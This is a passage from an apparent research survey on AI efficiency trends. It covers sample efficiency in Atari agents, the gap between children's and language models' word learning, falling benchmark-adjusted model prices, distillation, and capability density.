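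Baron and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that training a second model for an ensemble becomes the best use of compute above about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹, or 7,000 times what a compute-optimal model would use for one pass. For 33 trillion tokens, it is about 7 × 10²⁹, more than a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. For 1 trillion tokens, perhaps the supply in some specialised field, it is about 9 × 10²⁶, less than twice that estimate. Baron and colleagues tested corpora of at most 400 million tokens, so these larger thresholds are only a rough guide. The leading developers don't publish their token counts, so outsiders can't check whether these methods already reduce the amount of text the largest models need.

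## Comparisons with game-playing agents and with children

The Slowrun began only in 2026, so it can't yet show how data efficiency changes from year to year. Researchers who train programs to play video games have a longer record. These programs, called agents, use reinforcement learning, so their data are moments of play. Papers usually show how an agent's score rose as it played more. Children are another comparison, since they learn to talk from far fewer words than developers use to train a large language model.

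### Frames needed to reach a fixed score

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defined an algorithm's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the amount of experience it needs to reach a chosen score on a chosen task. He read S off published training curves rather than rerunning the algorithms. For each paper's date, he recorded the smallest S published by then, and fitted an exponential trend to those values.

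Dorner's best-known test bed was a set of 57 Atari 2600 games, with experience measured in screen frames. The first target was the median score of DQN, an agent that DeepMind trained in 2015 on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. The number of frames needed to match that score halved about every 11 months. With three later agents as the target, it halved every 10 to 18 months. Dorner also covered simulated robots that learn to walk, run, or spin and catch objects.

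| Tasks | What the agent receives | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | Screen images | 10 to 18 months | 1.6× to 2.3× |
| Simulated robots | Exact state of the simulation | 5 to 24 months (average 11) | 1.4× to 5.3× |
| Simulated robots | Images | 4 to 9 months (average 5) | 2.5× to 8× |

The rates in the last row cover only about two years and can't continue for long. If they continued, one of the simulated robots would learn to walk tolerably well from a single sample within six and a half years.

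The rates also depend on how the analyst treats periods without a new record. When the target is an agent called C51, the record changed only once in three years. Dorner's main method gives a doubling time of 18 months for that target. Counting only the papers that set a record gives 1.2 months, and counting all the time up to August 2020 gives 43 months. For the DQN target, where records fell more often, the estimate ranges only from 8 to 12 months across the same choices.

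Some of the progress came from developers starting to care about data. Rainbow, an agent from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient at low scores after researchers retuned it in 2019, mainly to update its parameters more often for each frame of play. The Slowrun's quick early gains have a similar explanation. As with language models, part of the data saving came from using more compute on each sample.

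The most ambitious Atari projects increased their training data from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion in about five years, a 450-fold increase. Developers used far more data even as agents became more data-efficient, because simulated frames were easy to generate and higher scores attracted attention.

### Atari 100k

Most later work on data efficiency in games uses a benchmark that fixes the data and compares scores. Atari 100k gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which takes 111 minutes at normal speed. The human tester whose scores serve as the reference had about two hours of practice. Researchers put every game on one scale with

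Normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

so 0 means random play and 1 means the tester's level.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human reference on both the mean (1.90) and the median (1.16) with two hours of play. DQN had reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games with 500 times as much data. Judged by the median, data efficiency doubled about every nine months over the 81 months between the two papers.

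Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reached a similar level with an agent called BBF, then tested it on 55 games (*Bigger, Better, Faster*, 2023). They describe two hours of BBF's play as roughly equal to 256 hours of DQN's in one comparison, and to 500 times as much play in another. Over the eight years between DQN and BBF, data efficiency therefore doubled every 11 to 14 months. These calculations each use only two agents, but they agree well with Dorner's range, and the BBF comparison includes 29 games outside the benchmark. Schwarzer and colleagues found that their design choices helped on those games too, so the gains didn't come only from tuning to the benchmark.

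BBF updates its parameters 32 times as often per action as DQN. Because BBF takes far fewer actions, it still makes only about 0.8 million updates, compared with DQN's 12.5 million, though each one adjusts a much larger network.

Progress since then is harder to judge. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named it as the record holder over a year later. Other agents published in 2025 had lower means: 1.65 in *Simulus* (2025), 1.62 in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) and 1.57 in *DyMoDreamer* (2025). This is weak evidence that progress stopped, because some of this work had narrower aims. The 1.62, for example, was a record among agents that learn a model of the game but, unlike EfficientZero V2, do not search ahead for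 the best move.

The averages are also unreliable. A few easy games can dominate the mean. An agent called DIAMOND, for example, has a mean of 1.46 but a median of 0.37. The mean reported for another agent, DreamerV3, is 1.12 in one paper and 1.25 in another.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, found that ensembles help here as they do with language models. Averaged over the middle half of all runs, an ensemble of five BBF-sized networks scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for one network. Training the ensemble took about eight times as much compute as training one network. A single network about as large as all five scored only 0.72 and took 14 times the compute. The researchers used a quarter of BBF's usual number of updates to save compute, so none of these scores is a record.

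Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF reached human level with a fifth of the experience needed by the agent it builds on, a fivefold data multiplier. A higher score after two hours of play doesn't by itself give such a multiplier.

### Why the same measurement is hard for language models

Dorner's method depends on the task staying the same. Atari games have not changed since 2015, so old and new agents face the same problem. But language benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and developers then move to harder ones.

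He also needed learning curves. A plot of score against frames shows how much experience an agent needed to reach any given score during training. Developers of leading language models usually publish only the finished model's scores, and often don't disclose even the total number of training tokens.

Finally, games have a natural unit of data, the frame. Atari researchers can compare frame counts directly, but token counts are harder to compare because a language model learns very different amounts from a token of spam and a token of a worked proof. Post-training also uses prompts, attempts, grades and expert answers. There is no agreed way to combine these into one total, and developers publish little about this stage.

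Even if language models had all this, their data efficiency might not improve at the rate seen in games. A game-playing agent produces its own data, so it can become more data-efficient by choosing more informative actions. A language model in pre-training has to learn from whatever text it receives. For the same reason, Dorner expected slower progress for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

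Reinforcement learning of language models is closer to how game-playing agents learn. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 90 million words for ten passes and saved copies along the way. They then trained some copies further by having them write stories and rewarding those that a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded highly for readability, coherence and creativity. A copy that had seen 90 million words before this further training ended up with higher grades than a copy that had seen 500 million words, counting repeats, and had no further training. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of pre-training.

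The gain in data efficiency is much smaller than it looks, because the 410 million words were repeat passes over the same 90 million. The method saved training but hardly changed the number of unique words. The 1 million words also can't include the stories the model wrote, because there were 331,200 of them, which would allow only about three words each. Nor do they include the text used to train Llama. The same grader set both the reward and the final score, so the model may partly have learned that grader's preferences. On a broader set of language tests, the extra stage changed the results little, apart from raising accuracy at keeping track of objects in a text from 30.3 to 33.1 percent.

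The experiment measures one method at one point in time. Estimating a yearly rate of improvement for this kind of training would require comparing methods from several years, using the same starting pre-trained model, tasks and grader for each.

### The gap between children and models

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, or at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which is at least 600,000 times as many. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a child has encountered 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13, which would make the ratio 25,000 to 250,000. Both ratios are far larger than the 13-fold data multiplier of the best Slowrun result.

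Frank asked whether children also get better at learning from each new word they hear. He used vocabulary checklists that parents of 1,841 children had filled in at least three times, at ages from 8 to 36 months, in American English, Norwegian and Japanese. His model gives each word a difficulty and each child an ability that grows with age. Leaving out the constants,

Log-odds of saying a word = κ × log(age) − difficulty

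If κ is 1, a child's odds of saying a given word grow in proportion to age, as they would if every hour of speech counted equally. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3. With a κ of 11, a child who is 10 percent older has about 2.9 times the odds. A model with κ fixed at 1 fits badly, and implies that children wouldn't say some of the words on these checklists until they were 21.

For comparison, he trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He measured how well the models predicted individual words as the amount of training text grew. The models' equivalent of κ clustered around 1, both within single training runs and across models trained on different amounts of text. The children's values were still far above 1 when he applied the same curve-fitting method to their data.

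The models' behaviour follows from the usual scaling law. If L = E + B/D^β, then

−dL/d(ln D) = β × (L − E)

so each proportional increase in text removes the same share of the loss that remains above the floor. Frank's fit gives a β of 0.32, which means that ten times more text roughly halves that remaining loss, however much the model has already read. In children, the equivalent share rises as they grow.

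Frank's result describes how children and one kind of model behave, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the acceleration. Children's memory and processing speed improve over those years, and so does their pronunciation, which matters because the checklists record what they say. Older children can also use words they already know to work out new ones. Frank considers all of these plausible contributors.

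The language models were also far from the most data-efficient available. Frank trained them without weight decay, which Kim and colleagues had to raise to 30 times its usual value to get the best results from limited text. Better settings would probably lower the loss, but they might not produce acceleration, since Kim and colleagues found similar exponents for all their recipes. A learner that accelerated like a child would have a data multiplier that kept growing as it read more.

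### Models trained on what children hear

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on the speech that individual children heard. The transcripts came from cameras that young children in 20 English-speaking families wore at home. The largest family's transcript had about 725,000 tokens, roughly what an average child hears in a month, and the transcripts from all the families totaled 2.8 million.

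In one test, the models had to choose between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, where guessing would score 50 percent. A version of GPT-2 scored 55 percent on average when trained on one family's transcripts, 58 percent with the largest set from a single family, and 67 percent with every family's transcripts combined. On two tests of knowledge about the world, every version scored within about one percentage point of guessing. Mixing speech from more families without increasing the total amount did not consistently improve scores. Feng and colleagues also found that the value of a family's transcripts depended on factors besides length, including how varied the language was and how the speakers interacted.

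The yearly BabyLM challenge limits training data to 10 million or 100 million words, which mix speech to children with other text. According to Mayer Martins and colleagues, the most promising gains in earlier rounds came from changes to the architecture and the training objective. GPT-BERT, one design that did well, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. When Feng and colleagues trained its larger version on all the families' speech, it scored 67 percent on grammar, the same as GPT-2, so its advantage may not extend to such small amounts of text.

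BabyLM is the closest thing here to a yearly series on the data efficiency of language models. Its scores would form a trend only if the organisers kept the tests and rules fixed, and someone would still have to convert the scores into data multipliers. The tests may be too insensitive for that conversion. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that a model trained on 90 percent of the 100-million-word corpus did about as well on most of the tests as one trained on all of it.

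### What the gap leaves out

The ratio of 600,000 compares learners with very different knowledge. V4 Pro can write code and solve competition mathematics, and much of its 33 trillion training tokens went towards abilities that no three-year-old has. The ratio therefore overstates how much text a model needs to match a small child's command of language. Training models on child-sized corpora removes that problem, but the tests still differ. Parents report which words their child says, while researchers score models on the probabilities they assign to text.

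Children also learn from much more than words. By age three, a child who is awake 12 hours a day has had about 13,000 hours of seeing and hearing things, handling them and getting answers from people, while a model trained on transcripts gets only the words. Evolution has also given children brains that are ready to learn language. Leaving this out of a child's data count is like leaving the teacher's training data out of a distilled model's count, although nobody knows how to convert what evolution provides into an equivalent amount of text.

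Simpler explanations have little support so far. Frank cites evidence that parents don't usually fit their language closely to a child's level, and that models don't learn better when researchers put easier text first. A learner's built-in preferences seem to matter. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe networks that learned to turn statements into questions by a shortcut based on word order. Later networks, trained on the same examples with a different objective, learned the rule based on sentence structure. Futrell and Mahowald treat sound, interaction, evolution and the amount of data as open research questions, and warn against assuming that the limits of today's models are limits in principle.

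Children show that a learner with eyes, hands, helpful adults and an evolved brain can learn a language from tens of millions of words. Language models therefore probably have a lot of room to improve, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a better method could close using text alone. It also doesn't measure how fast training methods are improving. Children need about as many words as they always did, so the ratio of a model's training text to a child's changes only when developers change how much text they use. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 110 times as many, so the ratio grew 110-fold even though training methods improved.

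## Price records at a fixed benchmark score

Developers rarely disclose how much computation a trained model needs to do a task. But they publish prices because they sell access by the token, and archived web pages preserve the old price lists. Researchers therefore track the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, then try to adjust for price changes that don't reflect changes in computation.

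### What a price contains

For a model that a company sells by the token,

Price of a task = markup × (hardware cost per operation ÷ utilisation) × operations per token × tokens per task

The markup is the price divided by the cost of running the model, and it is below 1 if the company sells at a loss. The hardware cost per operation is what one operation costs on a chip working at full speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for useful work, and it is often low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Only operations per token and tokens per task, which multiply to give the inference compute per task, are part of inference efficiency.

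Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 10 percent utilisation, 10¹⁸ useful operations cost about $5.60. A model with 10 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and costs about $0.0011. If the company charges twice its cost, the customer pays $0.0022. The company could halve that price by selling at cost, renting chips at half the price or raising utilisation to 20 percent. It could also halve it by switching to a model with half as many active parameters, or to one that needs only 5,000 tokens. Each change saves the customer the same amount, but only the smaller model and the shorter answer raise inference efficiency, and only if the answers are still as good.

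A model's price can change a lot while the model stays the same. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, which would look like a fivefold gain in efficiency to an analyst who looked only at the price. Willison (2026) reports that the company credited another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, with spreading the load better across its chips and with finding work that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. Skipping work reduces the number of operations, but most of the other changes raise utilisation by keeping idle chips busy.

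### The Price of Progress

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) make the fullest attempt to separate these parts. They collected old price lists from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, using Internet Archive copies from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they took the lowest price any provider charged. They took the models' scores, and the number of tokens each model used to complete the test, from Epoch AI's benchmark records. Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model that is cheap per token can still be expensive if it reasons at great length.

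They did this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software. If a provider changed a model's price, the new price became a separate data point. GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 points from 19 models.

They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

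where t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score), which stops a move from 95 to 99 percent from looking as minor as a move from 50 to 54. The constant β₂ is how fast the price of a fixed score changes. Their main results use only models on the price frontier, meaning that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price.

On that frontier, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and about 12-fold a year on AIME, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise as 5× to 10×. To estimate efficiency gains from these price falls, they first reduced the effect of changing markups by looking separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They also removed the part of the price fall that came from cheaper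 hardware.

| Benchmark | Models included | Yearly fall in price | After the hardware adjustment | 90% interval after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, all | 5.3× | 3.7× | 1.7× to 8.1× |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open-weight | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| GPQA Diamond | Every open-weight model | 1.2× | 0.85× | 0.4× to 1.7× |
| Mock AIME | Frontier, all | 11.7× | 8.2× | 3.7× to 18.1× |
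| Mock AIME | Frontier, open-weight | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× to 7.9× |
| Mock AIME | Every open-weight model | 2.7× | 1.9× | 0.96× to 3.6× |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier, all | 4.7× | 3.3× | 0.5× to 22.5× |

To adjust for hardware, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each rate by 0.70, using Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year. For open-weight frontier models on GPQA Diamond, this lowers the rate from 4.602 to 3.22 and the interval from 2.195–9.648 to 1.54–6.75. The widely quoted figure of 3× a year comes from this calculation.

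They may have removed slightly too much for hardware. The title of the Epoch AI page they cite gives an improvement in performance per dollar of around 30 percent a year, and dividing by 1.30 would leave 3.54×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the 3.22× figure in a forecast, also puts the hardware part at about 1.3× a year. But Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49× a year would leave 3.09×. That improvement was uneven, with little change until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These differences are all small compared with the interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

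The fall in price applies only to scores that some model has already reached. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because record-setting models were larger or reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per question. Holding the price fixed made much less difference to measured progress on the other two benchmarks.

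### What the remaining 3× includes

The remaining 3× reflects more than inference efficiency, because neither adjustment removes the effect of utilisation. Providers learned to serve many customers at once on the same chips and to keep those chips busier. The 3× also includes any savings from using numbers with fewer digits, which makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations.

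In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes makes a rough guess, mostly with training in mind, that for a fixed model and set of chips such engineering gains might be worth 20× over a careless early version, and perhaps 3× over one that engineers have already worked on for months. He also points out that these gains are limited, since utilisation can't exceed 100 percent and a number can't take up less than one bit. At 3.22× a year, the remainder comes to about 6.4× over the 19 months of price data. If better serving software contributed 3× of that, the gain in inference efficiency would be only about 1.6× a year, but nobody has measured the real split.

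Restricting the data to open-weight models probably removes some pricing effects. On AIME, the price fell 11.7-fold a year for all frontier models but only 4.7-fold for open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues also found a sudden drop in the price of closed models that score 40 to 60 percent on GPQA Diamond. This looks like a price war, and they found nothing similar among open-weight models. But competition among sellers of open-weight models may also have increased during the period, and some may have run at a loss.

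The choice of models matters more than either adjustment. When Gundlach and colleagues used every open-weight model, the adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond was 0.85×, meaning that the typical model needed slightly more compute each year for a given score. They explain that developers often aim for other qualities, such as speed, so a model can look wasteful on one benchmark and still be good value. The frontier is the right place to look for the least compute that a task needs. But using only frontier models makes the decline look steeper than it was, because the filter is stricter for later models. The first models stay in the data however overpriced they were, because no earlier model could beat them, while each later model is compared with a growing list of earlier ones.

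The form of the regression introduces an error in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues predict price from score and date. They also report a regression that predicts score from price and date, and solving it for price at a fixed GPQA Diamond score gives a decline of about 16× a year instead of 5.3×. (This assumes base-10 logarithms, which the other reported statistics imply.) The two regressions would agree only if every model fell exactly on the fitted surface. When scores are noisy, the regression that predicts price tends to understate the decline, and the one that predicts score tends to overstate it.

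The rate of price decline also varies with the score. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest, so a single yearly rate for inference efficiency averages over very different rates.

### Epoch AI's higher rates

Some estimates of the fall in price are much higher than 10× a year. Using data to early 2025, Epoch AI took a well-known model's score as a threshold, found the models that set new lows for the price per token at or above that score, and fitted a line through their prices. It did this for 21 combinations of threshold and benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40× a year, and the rates for all the combinations ranged from 9× to 900× a year. The median, calculated from the fitted prices that Epoch AI published, is close to 50×.

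Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is lower. They count how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, their data start later and so miss the earliest years of the market, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first two reasons probably explain less than they seem to. No reasoning model set a price record in Epoch AI's lines, so long chains of reasoning can't have distorted them much. An early burst of price cuts doesn't fit the data, because Epoch AI found the fastest declines in the last year it covered. The five lines that begin in 2024 show prices falling by roughly 180× to 900× a year.

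Those five lines contain only four or five models each and span seven to nine months. The steepest starts in May 2024 with GPT-4o, at $7.50 per million tokens, and ends in December with Microsoft's small Phi 4, which matched GPT-4o's GPQA Diamond score for $0.12. The price fell 62-fold in seven months, and converting that to a yearly rate assumes it would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. The lines for the older GPT-3.5 models, most of which cover more than a year, have slopes of only 9× to 18×.

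Epoch AI's later work supports this explanation. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the cost of answering a question, including the tokens used, on five tests of mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles. They found that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13× a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the decline was slower for games (39 to 43 percent a quarter) than for mathematics (50 to 52 percent).

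The decline also slowed with time, although this pattern was clear on only three of the five tests. On average across all five, the cost of a score fell by 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reached it (about 75× a year), and by 32 percent a quarter two years later (about 4.7× a year). An analyst who starts each line when a leading model comes out and stops eight months later will therefore find a very high rate, while one who mixes new and old achievements will find a rate closer to Gundlach and colleagues' figure.

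Falling markups could cause the same pattern. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new performance level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. They did not test this. If they are right, some of the fastest price declines reflect lower markups, and the later rate of about 5× a year is a better guide to how fast the cost of running models is falling.

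One example shows how much a single price can affect the result. A model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could answer GPQA Diamond questions for about $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. (Pplware names the older model as o3, but the release date is that of the smaller o3-mini.) The score is 75 percent after adjusting for guessing, which Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives as 81.25 percent of questions right. The cost fell by a factor of 725, or about 80× a year. If the newer figure uses Luna's price after the cut of 30 July, which the dates allow, a factor of 5 came from that one price cut to a model already on sale.

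### Price per token and price per completed task

The frontier studies assume a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how list prices changed across the whole market at constant quality, much as statistical agencies do for computers. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale, then fitted

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

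in overlapping windows of 13 months. The change in δ from one month to the next is the change in price with capability held fixed.

From January 2025 to July 2026, this quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.89), which is 40 percent a year, or a factor of 1.7. The prices of models already on sale fell by only 7 percent a year, so nearly all the improvement came from new models that were better than the old ones and cost about the same. Half of the total fall came in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini did. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026.

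Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed capability. Its price fell 1.6-fold a year for the median level of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for the 75th percentile, so averaging over the whole market doesn't fully explain why the 1.7× estimate is so far below the others. A median score in early 2025 was no longer new, and these rates fit reasonably well with the 1.7× that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest range of scores. Starting in January 2025 also leaves out the rapid declines of 2024.

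The 7 percent figure casts doubt on the assumption that prices follow costs. A model already on sale needs the same number of operations per token each year, so hardware improvements alone should make it about a quarter to a third cheaper to run. List prices fell much less than that. Some customers get unlisted discounts, but providers probably also earn more on their older models as time passes. When a new model then enters at a price that reflects current costs and competition, several years of small changes appear in the record as one large step.

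The capability scale is a further source of error. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs of contamination, so newer models may have seen the questions during training. Leaving out those six hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it reduces the price decline from 0.51 to 0.34 a year, or from 1.7× to 1.4×. With a different method of handling measurement error, leaving them out reduces the decline from 0.89 to 0.38. The decline changes more than the ranking because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

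In the first version of the paper, dated 1 September 2026, Zhu reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the fall in the price of each token. The price per task fell more slowly than the price per token over seven-month windows, by about 1.0 a year in logarithms, but faster over 13-month windows. Because the sign of the difference depends on the window length, the result is weak evidence for either conclusion. Zhu withdrew it in the revised paper, where the interval for every per-task estimate includes zero.

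Artificial Analysis did not begin publishing the tokens used per task until mid-2026, so Zhu had only one count for each model, from July or August of that year, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Better statistics could not have fixed this problem. Zhu concludes that calculating a price per task requires monthly token counts.

The only gap that remains in the revised paper is between the quality-adjusted price per token and the price of models already on sale. For the models included in both calculations, the gap is 0.43 a year in logarithms, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.82. The interval includes zero when the six suspect benchmarks are excluded, so even this gap depends on which benchmarks are used.

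### Distillation as the main cause

Byrnes accepts that inference has become about 3× more efficient each year, but he objects to treating this as steady progress in how models work. He thinks distillation explains most of it, because better teacher models produce small models that reach scores that used to require large ones.

The person running the small model still saves, although the comparison leaves out the teacher's training compute. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation, along with better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, so the same 3× is consistent with both accounts. But the two accounts lead to different forecasts. If distillation is the main cause, the price of a given score will keep falling quickly only while developers keep training stronger teachers, whereas improvements in architecture would not depend on stronger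 teachers.

Byrnes proposes this without measuring it, but several of the price records are consistent with it. The price of high scores has fallen much faster than the price of low ones, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest greater use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs as a possible reason. In Zhu's data, small versions of larger models account for most of the biggest steps. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini contributed about 43 and 21 percent of the September 2025 step, and GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini about 66 and 33 percent of the May step.

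The same records fit other explanations. A company can improve a small model without a teacher model by overtraining it or using better data. A premium on new capabilities could also make the price of high scores fall fastest. Mixture-of-experts designs seem to matter as well. Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models made up most of the price frontier for scores above about 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, where ordinary models stopped improving. They caution that these models are also newer and may have better data and training, so the design may explain only part of their advantage.

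Researchers could separate these causes by training small models of one size on the same text, some without a teacher, some with a teacher from 2024 and some with one from 2026. If the newer teacher produced much better students, the experiment would show the gain from distillation directly, without requiring an estimate of profit margins.

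## Counting the operations, tokens and energy used per task

The energy a model uses on a task doesn't depend on the seller's profit margin, and the number of operations is also independent of the chips used. Few researchers have tracked either measure over several years, and most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download.

### Training and inference on one image task

The earliest comparison of the two kinds of efficiency, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, 2020), predates today's language models. Hernandez and Brown started with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of the photographs in a test called ImageNet. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's score, and counted the operations used. By 2019 the training compute needed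 had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown looked at inference more briefly than training. ShuffleNet, from 2017, matched AlexNet with an 18-fold gain in inference efficiency, or a doubling every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched a stronger network, ResNet-50, with a 10-fold gain in three and a half years, or a doubling every 13 months. They suggested that training and inference efficiency might improve at somewhat similar rates, but warned that they had many fewer data points for inference.

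Their training results show how much the two can differ. The table separates the part of each network's saving that came from fewer passes over the photographs from the part that came from fewer operations per photograph.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per photograph | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
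| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

A network that uses fewer operations per photograph in training also uses fewer when it runs, so the third column is a rough guide to inference efficiency. The network that takes the least compute to train to a given score is often not the one that takes the least to run. GoogLeNet needed less than a quarter of AlexNet's training compute but about 2.6 times as many operations to classify a photograph. EfficientNet-b0 improved training efficiency 44-fold but inference efficiency only about twofold. The 18-fold inference gain probably comes from a smaller version of ShuffleNet than the one in the table.

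Similar rates on this task are also weak evidence about other tasks. In translation, the training compute needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years, much faster than in image recognition, and Hernandez and Brown had no matching figure for inference. An image classifier processes each picture once, whereas a small language model can make up for its size by writing a longer answer. OpenAI started a public list of efficiency records when it released the study, but only for training.

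### The densing law

Since a language model uses about 2N operations per token, one way to track inference efficiency is to ask how few parameters a model needs for a given score. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, call this capability density:

Density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

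Nobody can train a reference model of every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimated the reference models' scores in two steps. They first trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula relating parameters and training tokens to the loss on worked answers to benchmark questions. Most models this small score no better than guessing, so the researchers used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. They could then work backwards through both fits to convert any model's score into a number of effective parameters.

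The paper measures the density of 29 openly released base models, which have had no post-training, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density achieved so far doubled about every 3.3 months, growing about 13-fold a year. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 had densities of around 3. One of those was MiniCPM-3-4B, from ModelBest, which employs some of the paper's authors.

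Much of this gain comes from overtraining. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training data, noting that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion and changes nothing else, then by the Hoffmann formula, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 82 billion parameters to reach the same loss. The density therefore rises from 1 to about 10. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, it rises only to about 3. Either way, the developer has used 15 times as much training compute.

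Density also doesn't account for how many tokens a model generates. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens gets the same density as a model of the same size that reaches the same score in 500. Xiao and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out post-trained models, and they recommend that future versions compare inference operations instead of parameters.

The rate also depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed number of parameters, accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 15 points a year if density had doubled every 3.5 months on this test too. Developers seem to have found ways to fit more reasoning ability into each parameter, but not more facts. A small model can therefore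 match an older, larger one on mathematics and still recall far fewer facts.

The density results are only weak evidence against Byrnes's view that distillation explains most of the gain in inference efficiency. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger ones they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. They suspect the developers had trained the others too little. The evidence is weak because a distilled model can have a lower density than its teacher and still be better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher. The comparison also predates the distillation of reasoning models.

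### Accuracy per watt and per joule

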